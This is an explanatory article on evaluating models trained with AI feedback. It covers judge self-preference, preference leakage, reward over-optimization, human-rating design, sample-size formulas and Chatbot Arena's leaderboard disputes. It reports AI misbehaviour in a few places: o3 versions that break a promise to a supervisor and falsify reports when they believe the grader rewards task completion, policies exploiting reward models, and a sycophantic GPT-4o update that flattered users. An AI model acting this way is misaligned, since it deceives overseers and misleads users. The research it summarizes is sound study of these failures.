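The human ratings come from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update from the organization that ran the voting site. On this scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so Starling's 6-point lead means people would prefer it to OpenChat about 51% of the time. Starling ranked tenth of the 16 models listed. It scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on MT-Bench, 8.09 to 7.94, but it was 29 points behind a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the human ratings, which corresponds to a win rate of about 46% for Starling.

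AlpacaEval then used GPT-4 to judge how often a model beat an older OpenAI model. Starling's odds of winning were 11.5 to 1 and OpenChat's were 7.7 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the ratio of these odds implies that GPT-4 would prefer Starling to OpenChat about 60% of the time. Given the number of votes and test questions, the range is roughly 48–53% for people and 52–67% for GPT-4. We would expect these figures if GPT-4 had rewarded its own preferences, but they don't prove it. The voters also asked different questions from AlpacaEval's, and AlpacaEval did not yet correct for length.

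Zhu and colleagues warned that human raters may have different preferences from GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. They wrote that the training mainly improved style, in ways that affected helpfulness and safety, while knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed the same or got slightly worse. They said Starling had surpassed other models as judged by GPT-4's preferences, and suggested adding high-quality human data.

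MT-Bench scores could also differ from voters' preferences for models that had not learned from Nectar. A later leaderboard file on Hugging Face gives GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, also from November 2023, a score of 8.32, so the claim about Starling's rank needs qualification. Zhu, Frick and colleagues reported 8.12 for Starling's successor in *Starling-LM-7B-beta*. Yet human ratings in *Arena Learning* (2024) put the successor 56 points ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, enough to win about 58% of comparisons. GPT-4 may have favored a model from its own family, or MT-Bench may have been too imprecise to rank the two.

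### Do judges favor their own answers?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested self-preference with news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and people. Each model compared its own summaries with the others' without being told who wrote them.

Panickssery and colleagues' design can reveal bias even without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average probability of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's with a probability of 0.5. If both judged by the same fair standard, the two numbers would add to 1, whichever model wrote better summaries. A total of 1.2 means at least one of them favors itself. The researchers found totals above 1 for every pair of models.

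"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" tests whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of other models and people 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%, and the better they recognized their own summaries, the more they favored them. On one of the two datasets, swapping the source labels made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favor the summaries wrongly labeled as their own.

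A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, whose answers can be checked, to separate merit from bias. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, judging each pair in both orders.

When strong judges disagreed with the other model about the correct answer and picked their own, they were mostly right. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in about 97% of the cases where it picked its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

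Both figures can be true because Qwen's answer was rarely the wrong one. They imply that it was correct in roughly 96 of every 100 such pairs, so a judge that always picked its own answer would have been nearly as accurate. A judge can therefore have high overall accuracy and still be unable to detect its own mistakes.

Even the 86% may not be favoritism, because a model that makes an algebra mistake may accept the same mistake in anyone's work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They subtracted any preference that remained, since it could not be self-preference.

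| Judge and task | Chance of picking its own inferior answer | Chance of picking another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54% | 34% | +20 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 33% | 38% | −5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 44% | 21% | +23 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 39% | 32% | +7 points |
| GPT-4, XSum news summaries | 47% | 70% | −23 points |

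The figures are average probabilities, so the 54% for Qwen isn't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' count of 86%. Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after the subtraction. On news summaries like those in the 2024 study, GPT-4 was less likely to pick its own inferior summary than another model's. But some judges, especially larger Qwen models, still clearly favored themselves.

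The evidence is weaker for open-ended questions because other AI models decided which answer was inferior. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also relied on outside judges. It measured self-preference against the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, so it would miss any bias all three share.

Roytburg and colleagues' result reduces the concern about favoritism in judges, but not the concern about RLAIF. A model used as both labeler and judge brings the same errors to both roles, as well as the same preferences. If it approves a certain mistake as labeler, regardless of who makes it, the policy can learn that mistake from the labels, and the model will approve it again as judge.

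### Preference leakage

A judge may also favor a model that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They used SFT to train a copy of a small base model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 62% of the time when GPT-4o is the judge, and 38% of the time when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and 62% is 24% higher than that, so the score is 24%. The actual score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral 7B students was 23.6%.

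The scores were also high for Llama and Gemini (16.4%), but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama (−0.1%). Larger students, based on Qwen 2.5 14B, showed the same pattern. Every large score involved Gemini, so part of the effect may come from Gemini having unusual preferences. The judges disagreed in their students' favor, but no people judged these comparisons, so we can't tell which judge was closer to human opinion.

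Li, Sun and colleagues then varied how the training data was related to the judge, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral 7B students.

| What the student learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answers (SFT) | 23.6% |
| Answers by a model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts (SFT) | 19.3% |
| Answers by a model trained on the judge's answers, new prompts (SFT) | 22.3% |
| Answers by a close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo (SFT) | 8.9% |
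| Answers by a distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo (SFT) | 2.8% |
| The judge's preference labels (DPO) | 5.2% |

Training on a model's preference labels caused much less leakage than training on its answers. If the students are equally good, a leakage score of 5.2% means that each judge gives its own student a win rate of about 52.6% and the other judge gives that student 47.4%. That difference is still enough to hide a gain of 2 or 3 points or create the appearance of one. The leakage could be larger when the labeler ranks a pool that includes its own answers, as GPT-4 did for Nectar, because the policy can then learn the labeler's writing style as well as its preferences.

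Unlike the judges in the 2024 study of summaries, these judges didn't seem to need to recognize their students' answers to favor them. They could identify those answers no better than chance. But a small classifier trained to tell which of the three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left clear traces. Some of these were stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style, the leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralizing the format instead reduced it to 9.8%.

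When Li, Sun and colleagues mixed the related answers with human-written ones or with answers from many models, leakage rose with the share of related answers, with no safe threshold. Developers often don't publish their training data, so someone choosing a judge may be unable to tell how closely it is related to a model.

### Over-optimization against an AI labeler

A policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes in learning from the labeler, or differences between the labeler's preferences and people's. Using the labeler as judge can expose only the reward model's mistakes.

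*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* deliberately used the same model as labeler and judge. A fixed "gold-standard" reward model replaced people in labeling the training data for a second reward model. The researchers then optimized against the second model and tracked the gold model's score, which too much optimization can lower. If GPT-4 supplies the labels in RLAIF, it plays the gold model's role. A fall in the scores it gives during training is a useful warning that the policy is exploiting the reward model, but a rise doesn't show that people like the answers better.

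In the example with bulleted lists, suppose that halfway through training the judge reports a win rate of 57% for the new policy, and people would prefer it 55% of the time. By the end, the judge's win rate has risen to 63%, but the human rate has fallen to 53%. A developer who checks only the judge's win rate will keep training. The problem is worse under d-RLAIF, which has no separate reward model, because training directly maximizes the labeler's score.

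*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether researchers could study RLHF cheaply by using AI models in place of human labelers. GPT-4 agreed with people on 65% of pairs, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (66%). But using GPT-4 with a single prompt could still lead to different conclusions about training methods than human labels would, especially about over-optimization.

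The simulation with a single GPT-4 labeler did not reproduce the over-optimization that occurs with human labels because it lacked human inconsistency. GPT-4 is fairly consistent, so a reward model can learn its preferences with few random errors for the policy to exploit. People disagree with one another and with themselves. Dubois, Li and colleagues imitated this inconsistency by using 13 simulated labelers, which combined different models and prompts, and flipping 25% of the labels at random. With these changes, the simulation reproduced the over-optimization. An experiment with one AI model as both labeler and judge can therefore make long training look safer than it would be with human labels.

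AlpacaFarm also provides the best argument for circular tests. Its simulated labelers supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, with the random flips only in the training labels. The researchers then trained the same methods on human labels and had people judge the results. The simulated and human rankings of the methods had a correlation of 0.94. The equation for shared bias suggests why this can work. If every method gains about the same amount from the bias, all the scores are too high but the order is right. A circular test is thus more useful for choosing between similar training methods than for estimating how much any of them helped. It can still rank methods wrongly if one gains more from the labeler's biases than another, as might happen with longer or stronger optimization.

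### Models that learn to follow the grader

The bias described so far comes from fixed habits, such as using lists. A capable model could instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

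A model that does whatever its grader rewards behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader and the developers prefer. One copy was trained on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents saying that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

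The researchers had to specify both the grader's and the users' preferences, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style may adopt it on the assumption that users like it too. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might then realize it was being tested. In one transcript, a model said it should follow the users' preference because that was what graders would reward.

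In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

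The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. Across 14 programming tests, the later versions also followed the grader more on harmless matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The trend was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

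Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but it often failed for the model trained to please users. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating version.

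This is only indirect evidence about RLAIF, because the grader in the documents scored code and none of the experiments compared human and AI preference labels. But if training on AI labels has a similar effect, the policy could adapt its responses to whichever judge it predicts will score them, and the shared bias would no longer be a fixed set of habits. A good score from a second judge might then reflect the same skill at pleasing graders.

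### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. In Xia and colleagues' summary experiments, the gains from corrected DPO were less than half as large when judged by GPT-6 Luna as when judged by the model that had supplied the accurate labels. However, a judge from a different company is not necessarily independent, because it may have learned from the labeler's answers or developed the same preference for headings and lists on its own.

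A second judge can't establish the real gain either. If the result is 63% with the labeler as judge and 58% with another model, at least one differs from the result human judges would give, but the true figure could be 53%, 58% or something else. Even if the two results are close, both judges may be biased by the same amount.

Several judges are better than one when their biases differ. Suppose two judges overrate the new policy's win rate by 10 and 5 points, and a third underrates it by 3. Their average is 4 points too high, so a true win rate of 53% is reported as 57%. If all three overrate it by 5 points, the average is also 5 points too high. A developer should leave the labeler off the panel, or at least report its results separately.

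A developer who suspects leakage can use the design from *Preference Leakage*. Two policies are trained from the same starting model on the same pairs, one with labels from model A and the other with labels from model B, and both models then judge the two policies. If A's policy wins 56% of the time with A as judge and 48% with B as judge, the choice of judge changes the win rate by 8 points, more than many reported gains.

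Held-out prompts test whether the policy generalizes beyond its training prompts. They don't remove shared bias, because a preference for lists, for example, carries over to new questions. In the leakage experiments, the scores came from benchmark questions outside the training prompts, and generating the training answers from new prompts didn't reduce the leakage.

Tests with checkable answers don't need a judge. Starling's MMLU score, for example, stayed flat while its MT-Bench score rose, a useful warning against reading the MT-Bench gain as a general improvement. But these tests don't measure the clarity and tone that preference training is often meant to improve, so they are best for checking claims about accuracy and catching losses that a judge might overlook.

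Changing the judge's instructions has given mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers. With the stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped some judges but increased self-preference in Qwen models. Li, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4 for preference leakage on human-labeled pairs that included answers by its students, such as Vicuna. It wrongly favored the students 17.8 points more often than it wrongly favored their opponents. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference only to 15.6 points, and telling the judge to avoid the bias didn't reduce it at all. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples worked best, reducing the difference to 7.3 points. The researchers needed the human labels to tell that the adjustment had helped and that some bias remained.

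## Testing helpfulness with people

The AI judges on a panel may share a bias, so people have to measure how much more helpful a policy has become. But people can answer several different questions about a model, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee good results on the others.

### Three meanings of "helpful"

| What the test measures | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Paid raters' preferences | Which answer do people prefer when they read both? |
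| Users' preferences in their own conversations | Which model do people like better for the things they want to ask? |
| Results on a task | Do people do better with the model's help? |

Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back. A paid rater may prefer the answer with clear steps and a friendly tone. The tenant knows the landlord has already refused once and may find those steps useless. Even the answer the tenant likes best could give the wrong deadline and cost them the deposit.

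Paid raters work well for comparing two versions of a policy, because the developer controls the prompts and can reuse them. Lee and colleagues ran their human evaluation this way.

Users know what they wanted, which a rater has to guess. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a service that shows people two answers side by side during their own chats and ranks models by which answers people choose. The ranking adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, since people may prefer a model just because it is faster. User satisfaction is not always "the ultimate end-to-end metric", as an LMSYS presentation of Chatbot Arena called it, because a tenant can like an answer and still miss the deadline.

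Task results come closest to what most people mean by help, but they are the most expensive to measure and cover only the tasks tested.

### Running a blind comparison

To compare a new policy with the old one, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Draw prompts at random from real conversations, with permission and without personal details, and leave out any that the policy saw in training.
2. Have each policy answer every prompt once, with the same settings.
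3. Hide the models' names and put the new policy's answer first on a random half of the prompts.
4. Give the raters written criteria and let them call a tie.
5. Have several raters label some of the prompts independently, to measure how often they agree.
6. Check whether the new policy still wins when the two answers are about equally long.

The win rate depends on how ties are counted. If the new policy wins 40% of comparisons, loses 30% and ties 30%, its win rate is 55% when each tie counts as half a win and 57% when ties are left out. Publishing all three shares lets readers calculate either figure.

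Two raters choosing at random agree on about half of all pairs when ties aren't allowed, so agreement should be compared with that baseline. Cohen's kappa does this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With 65% agreement, kappa is (65 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.3. A low value could mean that the instructions are vague, that the answers are nearly equal or that people want different things. Reading some of the disputed pairs usually shows which.

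Randomizing the order of answers cancels position bias but not bias from length or style, as Dubois and colleagues point out about the original AlpacaEval. If the new policy wins 55% of all comparisons but only 50% of those with answers of similar length, its longer answers may explain the gain. Someone then has to read the longer answers and decide whether the extra text is useful.

Factual errors are harder to catch. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating each quality separately made AI judges noticeably better at assessing accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. A rater who doesn't know that a deadline is wrong can't mark the answer down for it on any scale. Where accuracy matters, raters need the relevant knowledge or time to look things up.

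Results from human raters are also hard to extend. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on executives' decisions, notes that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. Including the old policy in every round gives each group of raters the same baseline.

### How many comparisons

The number of comparisons depends mostly on the size of the gain. By convention, a test should report a difference only 5% of the time when there is none (5% significance), and should detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time (80% power). For a true win rate $p$ and no ties, it needs about

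$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

comparisons. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and set the significance and the power.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Halving the gain you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. A test on 100 prompts, a common size, will usually fail to detect a true win rate of 55%. Ties reduce the number needed somewhat, because they add less variance than wins and losses. With the 40–30–30 split above, about 550 comparisons are enough.

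The comparisons also have to be independent, but three labels on the same prompt are correlated. If raters agree 65% of the time on evenly matched answers, their labels have a correlation of 0.3. With $m$ labels per prompt and a correlation of $r$, the total number of labels has to grow by a factor of $1 + (m-1)r$, which is 1.6 for three labels. The developer would need about 1,250 labels on 420 prompts to match 780 prompts with one label each. Unless prompts are scarce, it is therefore cheaper to give most prompts to one rater and only a subset to several.

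A small team of raters causes the same problem. Suppose each person labels 50 pairs, and personal taste creates a correlation of only 0.02 among that person's labels. The factor is then 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the test needs nearly twice as many labels. Using more raters with fewer pairs each would avoid most of this increase.

### Correcting a judge with a human sample

A developer who can't afford thousands of human comparisons can combine a small number of them with many verdicts from an AI judge. Alone, the human sample is too imprecise and the judge is biased, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out. The correction is the one that Xia and colleagues applied to training labels. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

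$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{\bar{J}_{\text{all}}}_{\text{judge, all prompts}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar{H}_{\text{shared}} - \bar{J}_{\text{shared}}\big)}_{\text{people minus judge, shared prompts}}$$

Suppose the judge prefers the new policy on 60% of 10,000 prompts. People label 300 prompts of the same kind, chosen at random. On those 300, the judge prefers the new policy 61% of the time and people prefer it 54%. The judge's rate is 7 points higher than people's, so the estimate of how often people would prefer the new policy is 60% − 7% = 53%.

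This removes the bias but may not add any precision. If the judge and the person agree on 75% of the shared prompts, their disagreements on the other 25% make the measured bias uncertain. The estimate of 53% then has a standard error of 2.9 points, the same as the 54% estimate from human labels alone, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts have not improved precision.

A weighted version does better. Rearranging the formula and giving the judge a weight of $\lambda$ produces

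$$\text{estimate} = \bar{H}_{\text{shared}} + \lambda\big(\bar{J}_{\text{all}} - \bar{J}_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

In this form, the judge's only job is to tell us whether the 300 prompts were typical. It liked the new policy slightly more on those prompts than on the full set, so they were probably a little favorable to it, and the human figure should come down. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the plain correction, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best value:

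$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(H, J)}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(J)}$$

where $n$ is the number of shared prompts and $N$ the number that only the judge sees. In the example it is about 0.49.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 0.5 points, plus the bias | – |
| 300 human labels alone | 54% | 2.9 points | 300 |
| Plain correction | 53% | 2.9 points | 295 |
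| Best weighting | 53.5% | 2.5 points | 390 |

The best weighting improves the estimate's precision as much as collecting about a third more human labels would, which is useful when each label costs several dollars. But the 95% interval for the new policy's win rate still runs from about 49% to 58%, which includes 50%, so we can't conclude from this test that people prefer the new policy.

As with training labels, the shared prompts must be a random sample, not just the hard cases. The developer must also remeasure the bias for every new policy, because a judge that overrates one policy by 7 points may overrate the next by 2.

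### The limit on savings

More judge verdicts would hardly help. Dorner and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no scores and random samples, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. This holds even with unlimited judge verdicts. When two policies are evenly matched and the judge has no overall bias, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Agreement of 65% is then worth at most 10% more labels, 75% a third more, and 85% nearly twice as many. People themselves often agree on fewer than 85% of pairs, so a large saving is unlikely on ordinary chat.

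Dorner and colleagues also found a simpler limit for models at the frontier. If the judge's agreement with the correct scores is no higher than the tested model's own score, the best method can at most double the value of the human labels. This applies, for example, when a judge that is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions tests a model that is right on 90%. It usually doesn't apply when comparing two similar policies, because the win rate is near 50% and the judge agrees with people more often than that, so the correlation sets the limit instead.

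In their tests with real data, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts consistently helped. Earlier work they review rarely found gains above 50%, and *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports gains of about 50% for image classifiers.

Agreement alone is a poor guide to how many human labels an AI judge can replace. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. On 5,360 comparisons involving GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human vote 72% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo won 76% of these comparisons, so a judge that always picked it would have agreed more often. The correlation between GPT-5.2's verdicts and the human votes was only 0.18, which makes the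 verdicts about as useful as 3% more human labels.

Xu and Sun then trained a classifier to predict, from the text of the prompt and answers, which comparisons GPT-5.2 and people would agree on. Using GPT-5.2 as the judge only on those comparisons gave clearly more accurate estimates than using it on all of them. The classifier has to learn from human votes too, so the method suits a developer who already has some.

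### What Chatbot Arena measures

Chatbot Arena collects far more human votes than a single developer could pay for. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these votes into ratings, so a win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one. Visitors write new prompts every day, so the test is harder to memorize than a fixed set of questions. But visitors choose to take part and may not resemble the users of any particular product, and many may have no real use for the answers.

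In August 2024, the site's operators began to estimate how much of each rating came from style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength with style held equal. Each $z_k$ is the normalized difference between the two answers on one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists). The difference is relative to the total, so a 20-token gap counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Each $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly voters respond to that feature.

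Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while the three kinds of formatting had coefficients of 0.019 to 0.031. Between equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the normalized scale would win about 56% of the time, while an answer with one unit more of bold text would win 50.5% of the time.

After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone.

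LMSYS warns that the method analyzes observed votes without varying style experimentally. Like AlpacaEval's length correction, it may therefore give too little credit to answers that are both long and useful. The adjusted ranking compares models with style held equal, and doesn't necessarily rank them by accuracy or usefulness.

### The dispute over the leaderboard

In April 2025, the leaderboard included a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that was made to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

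Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules favored large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team found that a company could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

The highest of many scores tends to be too high by chance. With 1,000 votes, a rating is accurate to within about 20 points. If 27 equally good versions each had 1,000 votes, the highest rating would be about 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names and got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

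The site's operator, now called Arena, replied that the two ratings had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was noise. This is true, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from noise. Arena's better argument was that the benefit is small and temporary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.6%. Simulations by Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains, but Arena pointed out that these depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied.

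Collecting new votes doesn't remove the advantage developers gain by choosing versions that voters really do prefer. The Decoder reported that Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if private testing helps developers suit their models to what millions of people prefer. Whether they are right depends on how well the votes measure what other users need.

Access to the votes and prompts was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When they trained a model on different mixtures of data, increasing the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tests. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, so the experiment can't show how much the model would gain with human voters. It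 also said that any company could submit private versions, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) still lets companies test several private versions of a model, and Arena still shares conversation data with those companies. But Arena now treats a score from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, and it publishes a list of retired models. Under the same policy, once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it before Arena publishes the score.

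Developers can make the same mistake in their own tests. If they have human raters compare ten versions of a policy and keep the winner, its measured win rate will be too high. They need a new set of comparisons for the version they chose.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The sycophantic new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the incident.

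The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28.

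The users' preference was probably real, so a larger trial would not have helped. In experiments described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than other answers. They also placed more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and morals. People who want reassurance can't easily tell from a single conversation that they got too much. In its first statement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

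Sycophancy needs its own test. A developer can write prompts in which the user is clearly wrong or describes a bad plan, and count how often each policy goes along with the user. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over behavior problems even when user trials look good. The same precaution makes sense for RLAIF because an AI labeler may also reward agreeable answers.

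### When people use a model for a task

A chat model can fail to help people even when it is able to give the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had agreed on the right level of care and listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

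The table shows how often each stage produced at least one relevant condition.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 91–99% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 66–73% |
| Participants' final answers, with a model | Under 35% |
| Simulated participants' final answers | 61% |

People without a chat model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had one. The groups didn't differ significantly on the choice of care, where about 43% of all answers were correct. With 600 answers per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 percentage points or more, so a smaller benefit or harm is possible.

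The help failed at two stages. The models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, and participants then often left correct suggestions out of their final answers. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read, participants left important information out of their first message. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

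The models' scores on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to participants' scores across models and scenarios. The models sometimes scored above 80% on the exam questions when participants using them scored below 20% on the corresponding scenario.

Simulated users were not much better at predicting how real people would do. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants and consult the same models. The simulated participants did better than real people and varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. Their success at choosing care only weakly predicted that of real participants, and their success at naming conditions didn't predict real participants' success at naming them at all.

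The models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions. The participants were not actually ill, which could have made them less careful or calmer. But a stronger model won't necessarily make up for a symptom the user leaves out, and only a test with users can show whether it does.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found a similar gap outside medicine. They had people answer 396 MMLU questions by talking with one of two models, which produced a dataset of 7,336 conversations. A model's accuracy when it answered alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it, and the two accuracies differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

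Their results are more encouraging about simulated users. Fine-tuning a simulator on some of the real conversations raised the correlation between its estimates and people's accuracy by more than 20 points on new questions, whereas Bean and colleagues had only given their simulator written instructions. A developer who has run one study with people could therefore use its transcripts to build a cheaper test for later versions of the model, and check that test occasionally against new participants.

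A developer would test an RLAIF policy this way by randomly assigning people the old or new policy, giving them a task with a known good outcome, and having someone score the results without knowing who used which policy. This takes many more people than a preference test because each person uses only one policy. Detecting a rise in success from 50% to 55% takes about 1,570 people per group, or 3,100 in all, while detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 side-by-side comparisons. A few dozen participants can't establish a gain of that size, but reading their conversations can still show where the policy fails to help.
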